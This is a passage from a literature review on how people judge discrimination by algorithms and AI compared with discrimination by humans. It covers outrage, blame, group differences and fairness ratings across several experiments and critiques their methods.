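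It is unclear what punishing an algorithm means. Xu and colleagues note that people might give low ratings only because such punishment is impractical. Their experiment with two algorithms helps to answer this objection. Both would be equally impractical to punish, but participants wanted to punish the one with free will more. One of the three questions also asked whether the algorithm should have to repair the harm, which only the people responsible for the algorithm could arrange.

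The free will explanation doesn't fit all the evidence from Bigman and colleagues. The algorithm made by the sexist company caused as much outrage as a person did, although nothing in its description suggested that it could choose freely. Free will may matter more for punishment and prejudice more for anger, but no experiment has varied both to test this.

The two groups of researchers also got different results for humanlike algorithms. In the last Chinese experiment, describing the algorithm as humanlike raised the average desire to punish from 4.43 to 4.97, compared with 5.52 for a person. In the United States, a humanlike description did not increase outrage. The countries, stories and questions all differed, so any of them could explain the different results.

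In a more recent Chinese project, *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) separately measured moral judgments, emotions and behavior in response to AI and human decision-makers who discriminated by education, age or gender. The table gives effect sizes calculated from their averages and standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes. A positive number means a stronger response to the human.

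| Discrimination | Moral cognition | Moral emotion | Moral behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Gender | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The three columns seem to correspond to moral evaluation, outrage and punishment, the reactions discussed in an earlier review, *人工智能决策的道德缺失效应及其机制* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024). In all three scenarios, the difference was smallest for cognition. People may largely agree that discrimination is wrong whether a person or a machine commits it, but feel less anger and less desire to act when it is a machine. If so, a survey that measures only whether people think a decision was wrong will understate the deficit.

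Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker response to people perceiving less *agency* (the ability to plan and act) and less *experience* (the ability to feel) in AI than in humans. However, ratings of experience had a correlation of 0.80 with whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI, so a mediation analysis can hardly separate the effect of perceived experience from that of any other difference between humans and machines. People also responded more strongly to AI when the researchers both made it seem humanlike and changed what people expected of it, but this result cannot show how much the humanlike presentation contributed.

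These studies are good evidence that the deficit is not limited to Western countries, but they are not fully independent because the psychologist Feng Yu worked on all of them.

### Reactions to real incidents

In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter posts about real incidents. The AI incidents included Amazon's hiring tool, COMPAS, crashes of self-driving cars, and a program that predicted British students' exam grades. The human-only incidents included ordinary road accidents and university admissions scandals.

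Posts about the human incidents were somewhat more likely to blame someone (r = 0.22), and they mentioned bias more often. An outrage deficit would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the two sets of posts. An admissions scandal differs from a biased hiring tool in who was harmed, how badly, and what the people responsible knew. Some of the AI posts also discussed AI-generated art and text, which may have involved no comparable injustice. Even so, people were willing to blame software, and the algorithm was their most common target.

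### The Dutch experiment

The strongest evidence that people don't generally judge discrimination by an algorithm less harshly comes from the Netherlands. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,483 participants. They tested whether citizens hold a public organization less responsible when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and found no evidence that they do.

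A small sample is unlikely to explain why the study found no difference. Even if only a third of the participants read about human discrimination, a sample of this size would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, which is less than half the smallest deficit in the experiments by Bigman and colleagues. If the Dutch public judged algorithms less harshly to anything like that degree, the experiment should have detected it.

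Participants held the organization more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. A public body could escape some of the responsibility by buying a discriminatory system rather than building one, even though it would still have chosen to use the system and citizens would suffer the same harm.

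The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, may have influenced the result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the scandal. They found no sign that the officials followed advice selectively, and suggested that the scandal had made the officials more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. Citizens who remember it might likewise be unwilling to excuse a public body just because it used software. The 2025 experiment took place in only one country, so people elsewhere might respond differently.

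### Outcome, sector or target?

The deficit appears for race, gender, age and education, and in both hiring and credit, so the kind of discrimination does not explain why the Dutch result differs. The severity of the outcome might matter, but the experiments have not varied it systematically while comparing algorithms with people.

The sector is a more plausible explanation. Bigman and colleagues wrote about private companies, while the Dutch experiment concerned public services. Citizens may expect a government to answer for every decision, however it is made, and they often cannot switch to another provider. But the experiments also differ in country and in what participants judged, so the effect of the sector is unknown.

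The difference probably depends more on whether people are expressing outrage or assigning responsibility. Outrage at a discriminatory act depends partly on the motives behind it. Responsibility can depend instead on who chose the decision-maker and who had a duty to supervise it, and an organization has these obligations whether it employs a person or installs a program. The findings fit this distinction fairly well.

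| What participants judged | Where | Milder response when an algorithm discriminated? |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discriminatory act | US, Canada, UK, Norway | Yes |
| Desire to punish the algorithm or person | China | Yes, though not significantly in the first experiment |
| Blame, punishment and anger toward a company | US | Yes, by about 5 points out of 100 |
| Whether a company intended to discriminate | US and Canada | Yes |
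| Whether a company should apologize, run an audit and hire more women | Norway | No significant difference |
| Responsibility of a public body | Netherlands | No |

Organizations are not always judged the same for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. The company in the third row received less blame when it used an algorithm. Participants in that study compared two companies side by side, which may have drawn attention to a difference they would otherwise have ignored. In another AeonTech study, outrage at the company after the discrimination did not differ significantly whether an algorithm or a person was responsible.

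People also seem to blame software differently from the people who develop and use it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found in *Blaming Humans and Machines* that an openly discriminatory explanation for a decision increased blame of an AI system's developers and users, but not of the system itself.

The Norwegian study comes closest to a direct test because the same people judged both the act and the company's obligations. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but did not differ significantly in how strongly they wanted the company to apologize, investigate and hire more women. With only 155 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference in these demands. A stronger test would use one discriminatory decision, vary whether a company or a public body was responsible, and measure every participant's outrage and views on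 responsibility.

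## Do members of the disadvantaged group react differently?

Members of a disadvantaged group do not always object more strongly than other people to a discriminatory algorithm. When researchers say outright that an algorithm gives Black applicants lower scores, White people and people of color condemn it about equally. The groups differ more clearly when people imagine that software has treated them worse than a friend of another race and have to work out why. People of color then trust the software less than when the friend is treated worse, while White people trust it more.

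### Losing out to a friend of another race

The evidence on friends comes from Kim and colleagues, who recruited 658 US residents through Prolific in August 2022 and excluded 54 for not following the instructions or failing an attention check. Of the remaining 604, 442 were White and 162 were people of color. Half read nine scenarios in which an automated service treated them worse than a friend, and half read versions of the same scenarios in which it treated the friend worse.

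The services included a bank, a car insurer, a job site and a program that rates recorded job interviews. In the other scenarios, a voice assistant misunderstood one of the friends more often, an airport kiosk sent one to an immigration officer, and a booking site showed fewer hotel rooms to one of them. A social network flagged one friend's posts more often, and a health app estimated a higher risk of infectious disease for one friend.

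The table shows group averages across the nine scenarios, on scales from 1 to 7. The averages come from the published *regression*, a calculation that estimates how several factors together relate to an outcome.

| | White, participant worse off | White, friend worse off | People of color, participant worse off | People of color, friend worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | 3.14 | 3.09 | 2.83 | 3.31 |
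| Trust | 2.84 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| Negative emotion | 4.53 | 4.76 | 4.98 | 4.19 |
| Tendency to question | 4.69 | 5.37 | 5.35 | 4.88 |
| Likelihood in everyday life | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.07 | 3.96 |

Among White participants, average trust was 0.278 points higher when they were worse off than when the friend was. The interaction with race was −0.674, so among people of color, trust was about 0.4 points lower when they were worse off (0.278 − 0.674 = −0.396). Both effects are statistically significant.

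White participants felt about a quarter of a point less negative emotion when they lost out than when the friend did. The interaction was a full point in the opposite direction, so people of color felt about 0.8 points more negative emotion when they lost out themselves. White participants were also about 0.7 points less inclined to question a decision against themselves than one against the friend. Here the interaction was nearly 1.2 points in the opposite direction, so people of color were about half a point more inclined to question a decision against themselves.

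#### Were the patterns really opposite?

White participants showed the opposite pattern to people of color in trust and in the tendency to question, but their fairness ratings hardly changed. The difference in fairness was 0.048 points (p = 0.645), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.25. Kim and colleagues nevertheless report "the opposite patterns" for both perceived fairness and trust. People of color account for about nine-tenths of the interaction for fairness, whereas White participants account for more than half of the interaction for skepticism. The drop in White participants' negative emotion was not quite significant (p = 0.067).

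The results also don't support Kim and colleagues' claim that people of color considered discrimination against themselves more likely in the real world than discrimination against other races. The difference was only 0.11 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.567). White participants, however, rated the scenarios 0.82 points more likely when the friend was the one who lost out.

White participants were about as suspicious of a decision against a friend of color as people of color were of a decision against themselves, so describing the patterns as opposite also exaggerates the difference between the groups. All the White participants chose a friend of color, so "friend worse off" meant that a person of color lost out. In that situation, White participants' trust averaged 2.57 and their tendency to question averaged 5.37. When people of color were worse off themselves, their averages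 were 2.49 and 5.35. Fairness and negative emotion differed somewhat more between the groups, which is unsurprising because the fairness question asked how fair the outcome was "for you".

A likely reason is that participants in both groups suspected discrimination mainly when a person of color lost out. Participants were never told in the scenarios that race explained the difference. A White man whose Black friend gets a cheaper loan may assume that the bank's software made an error or used information about their finances. A Black man whose White friend gets a cheaper loan has more reason to suspect that race was the cause. Kim and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people attribute a setback to discrimination when they consider it unjust and think it happened because of their social identity. Consistent with this theory, White participants rated such software as less likely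 to disadvantage them than to disadvantage a friend of color.

#### Which scenarios drew the strongest reactions?

The scenarios about insurance premiums, salaries and interest rates drew the strongest reactions, while the disease-risk estimate, the automated job interview and the voice assistant drew the weakest. The ranking was similar whether the participant or their friend was worse off. Kim and colleagues conclude that people object more when discrimination has explicit economic consequences.

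The job interview doesn't fit that conclusion well, because losing a job offer can cost much more than a higher premium. In the scenario, two friends with similar experience do equally well, but only one gets the job. An employer with one vacancy has to reject somebody, but an insurer doesn't have to charge one of two similar drivers more. Participants could therefore easily explain the job result without discrimination. They also rated this scenario the most likely to happen in everyday life. The scenarios differed in many ways besides money, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of economic loss.

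The difference between the racial groups was more consistent. The interaction had the same direction in all nine scenarios for every reaction. It was statistically significant in all nine for the tendency to question, in eight for negative emotion, in seven for trust and in four for fairness.

#### The pooled group and the imagined friend

Kim and colleagues combined all 162 participants who were not White into a single group. Only about 80 of them would have read each version of the scenarios, too few to compare Black, Asian and Native American participants reliably. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison would require a larger sample. An average for all 162 could hide large differences between these groups, because they have different experiences with banks, employers and border officials.

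Of the people of color, 94 chose a White friend and 68 chose a friend from another minority. Being worse off than a White friend made the scenarios seem more likely in real life, but being worse off than a friend from another minority made them seem less likely. Pooling the two groups largely canceled out these effects, which explains the tiny average difference. The other four reactions moved in the same direction whichever friend people chose, although they seemed stronger when the friend was White.

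Asking people to imagine a friend makes the comparison concrete and lets participants match the friend to themselves in age, education and economic status without reading a long description. But people care about their friends, so a White participant who is upset when a bank overcharges a Black friend may react less when it overcharges a stranger. People without a close friend of another race had to think of an acquaintance or invent somebody, and their answers may be less informative.

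The design also has no neutral condition, as participants always did either worse or better than the friend. If White participants trusted the software less when they did better, they may have been worried about the friend, uncomfortable about their own advantage, or reluctant to appear indifferent to racism. A third condition in which the software treated both friends equally would help separate these reactions from a general dislike of automated decisions.

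Politics may also contribute. *Perceptions of Discriminatory Decisions of Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2024) analyzed data from 1,206 people on gender and racial bias and found that liberals trusted the outcomes less, felt more negative emotion and were more skeptical. Political differences between White participants and people of color could therefore explain some of the difference in their ratings. They are less likely to explain why ratings within each group differed between the two versions, because random assignment should have spread liberals and conservatives evenly across them. Still, liberal White participants may have reacted more strongly than conservative ones to a friend's loss.

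### Reminders of historical racism

All 716 participants in the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues read that an algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores. To test whether a reminder of past injustice would change how people judged this, the researchers had half of them also read a historical passage. It said that companies had refused to hire Black applicants while favoring White ones, and that Black people still have difficulty getting hired.

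The table gives the averages implied by the published regression, on a scale from −3 to 3. The minority group includes everyone who did not identify as White.

| | White, no history | White, history | Minority, no history | Minority, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | −1.32 | −1.59 | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| Procedural fairness | −1.11 | −1.47 | −1.46 | −1.08 |
| Interpersonal fairness | −1.34 | −1.57 | −1.35 | −1.04 |
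| Trust | −1.27 | −1.55 | −1.48 | −1.29 |

Without the historical passage, White and minority participants largely agreed. White participants rated the algorithm's process about 0.35 points fairer, but the groups did not differ significantly in the other three ratings. The passage made White participants more negative about the algorithm and minority participants more positive. All the averages stayed well below zero, so minority participants still considered the algorithm unfair after reading the passage, though slightly less so.

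The interaction between race and the historical passage was significant for all four ratings, which is good evidence that the two groups responded differently. The size of the change within each group is less certain. Minority participants rated all three kinds of fairness significantly higher after reading the passage, but their increase in trust was not significant. White participants' ratings fell on all four measures, but only the fall in procedural fairness was significant at the 5 percent level. The changes were also small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

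Lima and colleagues stress that minority participants became more positive even though the algorithm discriminated against members of their own group. The results for Black participants alone are less certain. Their fairness ratings rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points and their trust by 0.1, in line with the pooled group. But there were only 127 of them, and judging by the published standard errors, none of these increases would be significant by itself. Asian participants' ratings rose by similar amounts, although the story did not mention discrimination against Asian people.

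#### Why might the groups have diverged?

Lima and colleagues suggest that the passage may have made the algorithm look better to minority participants because it emphasized that human employers had been biased for generations. This would fit Pethig and Kroenung's finding that women were more likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative was a male evaluator.

If this is the reason, minority participants who read the history should have seen the algorithm as more objective. Participants rated four statements about objectivity, such as that the scores were "rational and objective". Minority participants' average rating rose by only 0.17 points, which was not significant. White participants' rating fell by about 0.33 points. These results give little support to the explanation for minority participants, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in perceived objectivity.

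The researchers also asked whether humans or algorithms were more biased, which tests the explanation more directly. Participants who learned nothing about how the algorithm worked already thought humans were more biased, with an average answer of 5.3 on a scale from 1 (algorithms) to 7 (humans). The published analysis compares answers between people who read different explanations of the algorithm. It does not compare people who read the history with people who did not, which would be a better test.

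The passage may have reminded White participants of racism they knew about but were not thinking about, while minority participants may have needed no reminder. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what people had in mind when they judged the algorithm. Lima and colleagues consider whether the passage taught White participants about racism they had not known of. This seems unlikely, because the passage did not significantly change how strongly people believed that racial injustice exists. Average agreement was already 1.9 out of a possible 3.

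White participants may also have wanted to avoid seeming racist after reading that White people benefit from discrimination. Lima and colleagues argue that if participants had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, both groups should have become more negative. This is a good argument against a general desire to please the researchers, but a weaker one against concern about appearing racist, which White participants may feel more strongly in a study about discrimination by White employers.

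Chance may also have contributed to the difference between the groups. White participants who read the history described themselves as about 0.3 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than White participants who did not. The passage probably did not change their answers, since most people described their politics the same way in a follow-up a month later. Random assignment seems to have put more White liberals in the group that read the history. Controlling for politics and beliefs about racial injustice shrank the interactions by roughly 20 to 30 percent, so this imbalance may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

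#### Explaining how the algorithm learns

Explaining that the algorithm learns from past human decisions had almost no effect on average ratings. People who read the explanation agreed more strongly that algorithms perpetuate human biases, by 0.6 points, or 0.8 points if they also read an explicit warning, but this did not make them rate the algorithm as less fair.

The warning may have affected White participants. It lowered their trust by about 0.6 points and their ratings of distributive fairness by 0.4 points, while minority participants' ratings barely changed. Both differences between the groups were significant, but they were two of eight such comparisons, and only the difference in trust remained significant in an analysis that treated ratings as ranks rather than precise quantities. These results are a reason to repeat the experiment, but not strong evidence that warnings work only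 on White people.

### When an algorithm seems to stereotype

Members of a disadvantaged group may also care about how an algorithm came to treat them badly. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied women, African Americans and older adults, groups that the law protects from discrimination (*protected classes*). They propose that people object more when an algorithm seems to engage in "human-like social categorization", sorting people into groups such as "women" or "the elderly" and judging them accordingly. People expect software to be neutral, so they may find its stereotyping especially inappropriate.

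#### Complaints from older consumers

The researchers first looked at complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2018 and 2021. From 621,219 written complaints, they selected 2,244 that came from older people and contained words such as "algorithm", "software" or "computer". They counted 264 of these as discrimination complaints because the text contained terms such as "bias" or "fair". They also searched for words linked to stereotypes of older people, such as "senile", "grandchild" and "vacation".

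Complaints of discrimination were about a fifth of a standard deviation more negative in tone and more often contained a stereotype word. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti interpret this as initial evidence that older people react badly because they think algorithms stereotype them. The word searches are too crude to support that interpretation. A customer may mention a grandchild without accusing an algorithm of stereotyping. The search for "fair" also picks up "fairly" and the name of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that people complaining about credit records may well cite. Long complaints are more likely to contain any given word, so length alone could make complaints that mention discrimination more likely to mention vacations too.

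#### Four experiments

In one experiment, 191 women read about a technology company whose recruiting algorithm either discriminated against women or favored them. Their average attitude to the company was 2.53 out of 7 when the algorithm discriminated against women and 3.55 when it favored them, a large difference (d of about 0.8). Even the company that favored women scored below the midpoint of 4.

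The women also rated how much the algorithm had relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are emotional. These ratings were about one point higher when the algorithm discriminated against women. In the mediation analysis, however, perceived stereotyping accounted for only 0.2 of the 1.02-point difference in attitude, so most of it came from something else, perhaps the harm itself.

The other three experiments varied whether participants learned why the algorithm was biased. Each used a different reason:

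- **Unrepresentative data:** a hospital's face-recognition system had learned from data that did not reflect the people it had to recognize.
- **A proxy:** a car insurer's algorithm relied on a characteristic that correlates with race, as a ZIP code can.
- **A statistical rule:** a university's system for offering courses relied on historical information about women.

The table shows the average willingness to recommend the hospital and the average attitudes to the insurer and university, all from 1 to 7.

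| Story and participants | Discrimination, reason given | Discrimination, no reason | Favoritism, reason given | Favoritism, no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 366 African Americans | 3.24 | 4.04 | 3.93 | 3.76 |
| Insurer, 380 African Americans | 1.81 | 2.34 | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| University, 422 women | 4.66 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 4.49 |

Participants reacted more negatively to discrimination when they learned it came from unrepresentative data or a proxy than when they learned it came from a statistical rule. The reason made no significant difference when the algorithm favored their group. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that people see stereotyping in unrepresentative data and proxies but regard a statistical rule as objective. They warn that the milder response to statistical rules could make a harmful practice seem legitimate.

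The main experiments on the hospital, insurer and university do not establish that perceived stereotyping caused these differences. Separate studies tested whether each reason made the algorithm seem to categorize people as humans do. Participants may instead have been judging how careless the organization had been. A hospital that uses unrepresentative data has made an avoidable mistake, whereas a university that uses accurate historical information may seem to have done its job. This would produce the same pattern even if participants did not see the algorithm as humanlike.

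When no reason was given, discrimination did not always provoke a stronger reaction than favoritism. African Americans were no less willing to recommend the hospital when its system discriminated against Black doctors than when it favored them, and women's attitudes to the university did not differ significantly. Women's attitudes to the insurer did differ greatly, by almost two points. Kim and colleagues similarly found stronger reactions to insurance premiums than to a voice assistant that failed to recognize someone. This may be because people see charging someone more as a decision about that person, rather than as a malfunction like failing to recognize a face or voice.

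All participants belonged to the group that the algorithm discriminated against or favored. The experiments therefore show what affects the reactions of women and African Americans, but not whether men and White people would react differently to the same stories. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti recommend studying people outside the protected group. They also didn't compare an algorithm with a human decision-maker, so it's unclear whether people find stereotyping worse when software does it.

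### Prejudiced replies from chatbots

Chatbot users can see a prejudiced reply without being its target. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants saw ChatGPT replies that either contained racial or gender disparities in salary or were unbiased. Black Americans and women considered large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, more trustworthy after unbiased replies than after biased ones. This accounted for their stronger intention to use the models.

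Perceived trustworthiness did not have this role among White Americans and men. White Americans were more likely to want to use a language model when its prejudiced replies matched their own implicit racial biases, and men were more likely to want to use one when its replies matched their implicit gender biases. Implicit biases are associations that people may hold without endorsing them.

The effect depended on whether the chatbot's reply fitted a person's existing associations, so people with different associations could respond differently. The results therefore do not mean that most White people or men prefer a prejudiced chatbot. They also do not contradict the finding that White people were suspicious when software treated a friend of color worse. Someone can condemn an unfair loan decision and still find a chatbot more useful when its answers agree with what they already believe, particularly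 if they don't recognize the answers as prejudiced.

Members of the disadvantaged group can also accept prejudice from a chatbot. Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,065 US adults in which a chatbot's reply contained an unsupported sexist stereotype. Politically conservative women considered the stereotype more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men did not show this effect. Women's reactions therefore differed by political orientation, which an average for all women would have hidden.

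### Can these results be reconciled?

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies depends on whether participants had to recognize the discrimination themselves. Lima and colleagues told participants that the algorithm disadvantaged Black applicants, and the racial groups gave similar ratings unless they read the historical passage. Kim and colleagues left race out of the explanation, and the groups reacted differently to their own losses. Experience of discrimination gives people of color a reason to suspect it in an ambiguous case, but once everyone knows about it, that experience may have little effect on how unfair they judge it to be.

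This account has limits, because people who are more alert to discrimination can still believe that software is neutral. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatized groups also see less bias in a disparity when an algorithm produced it than when a person did. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a Black applicant may suspect an algorithm more than a White applicant does, but less than they would suspect a human manager.

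People may consider a biased score equally unfair whatever its source, but use the source to decide who is at fault. In the experiment by Lima and colleagues, explaining that an algorithm had learned from past decisions hardly changed its fairness ratings. Among people who had not read the historical passage, however, the explanation increased blame of the company by about half a point on a seven-point scale and reduced blame of the developers by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, who asked about the organization rather than the algorithm, also found that a reason for the bias changed attitudes.

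Minority participants became slightly more favorable to a discriminatory algorithm after reading about historical racism, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the other studies. The passage may have led them to compare the algorithm with biased employers, whereas neither Kim and colleagues nor Sarial-Abi and Giannetti drew attention to what a human would have done instead. But most minority participants already believed strongly that hiring was unjust, so they presumably did not need the passage to think of biased employers. Because the experiment included so few Black participants, it is weak evidence that reminders of racism make Black people more accepting of software that discriminates against them.

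## Is a discriminatory decision judged differently from one that is merely unfavorable?

People rate a decision as less fair when it goes against them, even if nothing suggests discrimination. In one experiment, failing a test lowered fairness ratings about 2.6 times as much as learning that the algorithm was biased. That ratio depends heavily on how researchers present the bias. No study has properly tested whether an unfavorable decision seems worse when discrimination caused it.

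### Why one rejection reveals so little

A rejected applicant may have lost to a stronger competitor or because of their race or gender, and they usually can't tell which. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and biased software selects 30 of the men but only 20 of the women. Without the bias, it would have selected those 20 women and 10 others. Of the 80 women it rejects, 70 would have been rejected anyway. Even if a rejected woman knows exactly how biased the software is, she has only a one in eight chance of being right if she blames the bias.

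Psychologists call this uncertainty *attributional ambiguity*. *The cost of doubt*, a study of such ambiguity and mental health among US adults, notes that these experiences are subtle and depend on context, so surveys capture them less easily than overt discrimination.

Being rejected several times doesn't make it much easier for candidates to tell whether they were discriminated against than being rejected once. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported on research into a hiring algorithm from Pymetrics. Of the candidates who submitted at least four applications, the algorithm turned down 10 percent for multiple jobs, more than independent decisions would have produced. These candidates may have thought that several employers had separately found them unsuitable. But repeated rejection doesn't prove discrimination, because an algorithm can keep rejecting someone for reasons unrelated to their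 social group.

### How much does losing matter?

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, measured the effect of outcome favorability in an experiment with 929 people in Germany. Participants imagined that an AI system was allocating tasks at work, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences, waited for 40 other, fictitious participants, and learned whether they had received what they wanted. Each participant got their preferred option in two of the four scenarios, chosen at random.

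On five-point scales, a favorable outcome raised perceived distributive fairness by 1.44 points, perceived procedural fairness by 0.83 and trust by 0.65. It was the strongest predictor of all three. Ratings of procedural fairness rose even though the procedure was the same for winners and losers. Participants knew that the decisions would not affect them, so a real loss might matter more.

Esch and colleagues suggest that discrimination could start a cycle in which disadvantaged groups lose more often, trust AI less and then miss out on its benefits, though their experiment did not include discrimination. Losing more often would not by itself create a large gap in average ratings. If software selects 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and a favorable outcome raises a person's rating of the procedure by 0.83 points, women's average rating would be only about 0.08 points lower than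 men's. A larger gap would need another cause, such as women recognizing the discrimination.

### Losing to an AI or to a person

People who receive an unfavorable decision may judge an AI less harshly than a human. Choi and Chao tested this in six experiments with 2,794 participants, drawing on *fairness heuristic theory*, which holds that people who cooperate with an organization risk exploitation, so they form a general impression of whether it is fair and use that impression as a shortcut for deciding whether to accept its decisions. People have little reason to examine who made a decision that favors them. They look more closely when it is unfavorable, and an AI may then seem fairer because it has no emotions to bias it.

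In the first two experiments, participants imagined a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project. A human resources manager or an AI system settled it, and the winner also received a job offer or a bonus. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair, unbiased and impartial the manager or AI was. The table gives differences calculated from the published regressions.

| Difference in perceived fairness | 177 students in Asia | 421 US adults |
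|---|---|---|
| Drop after losing, human manager | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Drop after losing, AI | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| AI's lead among losers | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| AI's lead among winners | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.31 (not significant) |

Losing lowered ratings of both the AI and the manager, but it lowered the manager's more. Choi and Chao conclude that winners do not distinguish between AI and humans. However, both estimates for winners slightly favor the manager, and combining them gives a difference of about 0.28 points that is close to significant (p ≈ 0.07). Winners may therefore slightly prefer a human.

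Two more experiments, with 248 Americans and 638 people from other countries, concerned an employee who had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The employee received no penalty, a three-month suspension or dismissal. Participants who imagined dismissal rated the AI as fairer than the manager, and those who gave higher fairness ratings were more willing to accept the decision and stay committed to the company. The AI was not rated as fairer when the penalty was a suspension, although that is also unfavorable. Participants may have considered a suspension reasonable and so had less reason to question who imposed it.

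Choi and Chao's evidence that people who receive an unfavorable decision react less negatively to AI comes from mediation analysis. This method can show that AI's higher fairness rating increases acceptance even if people accept its decisions no more often overall, because something else about AI may make them less willing to accept.

#### The behavioral experiment

Choi and Chao also tested whether perceived fairness affects effort. They asked 218 students to click on dots as they appeared on a screen. After a practice round, every student learned that an AI or a research assistant had judged their performance unsatisfactory. They then had to complete five more rounds before the final one. Students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant. Those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round, after adjustment for their first score. The AI's higher fairness ratings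 were linked to how unemotional it seemed, but not to how objective it seemed.

This experiment measured behavior and gave students a real, if minor, setback. But the students rated fairness after the final round, so those who had done well may have rated the extra practice as fairer for that reason. The result is weak evidence that perceived fairness made students try harder.

#### Does a warning about bias help?

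In the last experiment, 1,092 people imagined losing a bonus because of a decision by a manager, an AI system, or an AI system they had been warned could copy managers' biases. Choi and Chao report that the warning removed the AI's advantage over the manager. But their coding compares each group with the average of all three, not with the other groups. Their coefficients imply that the AI's advantage was about 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

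Even without the warning, the AI's lead was smaller than in the first two experiments. This may be partly because the manager and the AI now used the same company manuals. In the earlier experiments, the AI had learned from ten years of personnel data and the manager had ten years of experience.

Choi and Chao suggest that people may readily accept discrimination if it comes from AI, but they acknowledge that the losses in their experiments "might or might not be attributable to discrimination". In the disputes over credit, the colleague was always the same sex as the participant, which made sex discrimination an unlikely explanation. The experiments therefore show how people react to an ordinary loss, and people could react differently if they knew they had lost because of their race or gender.

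### When AI seems less fair

Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, found the opposite. In their first experiment, 541 Americans read a scenario in which either a patient died after brain surgery or they themselves lost a lawsuit. They rated fairness at 2.28 out of 5 on average when an AI doctor or jury was responsible and 2.72 when humans were.

Jones-Jang and Park argue that people expect AI to perform consistently and are more disappointed when it fails, but also excuse it somewhat because they think it has less control over the outcome. In their mediation analysis, perceived inconsistency lowered the AI's rating by 0.10 points and perceived lack of control raised it by 0.03. Together, these effects leave more than 80 percent of the 0.44-point gap unexplained. The surgeon's Harvard degree and years of experience may account for some of the rest, since the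 story gave the AI doctor no credentials.

A second experiment, with 599 people, tested the role of expectations more directly. Participants imagined that an AI or a human ruled against them in a lawsuit or rejected them for their dream job, after experts had put their chance of success at 50 or 97 percent. They rated the AI and the human as similarly fair at 50 percent, but the AI as less fair than the human at 97 percent. An applicant who is rejected after being told they will almost certainly get the job may suspect a serious mistake, and perhaps discrimination, though the experiment did not measure either suspicion.

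The conflict with Choi and Chao may come partly from the questions. Jones-Jang and Park asked whether the treatment or verdict and the situation were fair. Two of Choi and Chao's three questions were about bias and impartiality, and people are likely to rate a machine well on these even when they dislike its decision. The stories also differ, since favoritism is a more obvious worry in a ruling on a bonus, which is a judgment between two people, than in a botched operation, which is a failure of skill. Starke and colleagues likewise found that comparisons between humans and algorithms gave mixed results and depended strongly on context.

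An explanation can make a rejection seem fairer, whether an AI or a human makes the decision. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 people to imagine being rejected by an AI or a human recruiter. Explaining the decision by comparing the applicant with other candidates improved ratings of the outcome, the process and how respectfully the company had treated them. Esch and colleagues found no such benefit, but their explanations covered how the AI allocated places in general, not why a particular person didn't get one. A discriminatory employer could tell an applicant that someone else was better qualified, so an explanation that makes a rejection easier to accept could also make discrimination harder to recognize.

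### Bias against groups compared with a personal loss

In a 2019 experiment reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu varied both a person's own result and the algorithm's treatment of groups. They told 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Participants submitted their worker IDs, supposedly so that the algorithm could assess their past work, and were told whether they had passed. The result was random, as the researchers explained afterwards. Until then, participants had reason to think that something they wanted was at stake, unlike readers of a typical vignette.

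All participants also saw the algorithm's error rates by gender, age and race. In the unbiased version, all the rates were between 6.2 and 6.5 percent. In the biased version, the rate was 2.6 percent for men and 10.7 percent for women, with similarly large gaps by age and race. Participants had to answer questions about the algorithm correctly before continuing.

Failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the biased error rates lowered it by 0.40. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of failing as twice as large, but it is about 2.6 times as large. With a standard deviation of 1.5, Cohen's d is about 0.7 for failing and 0.3 for the biased error rates.

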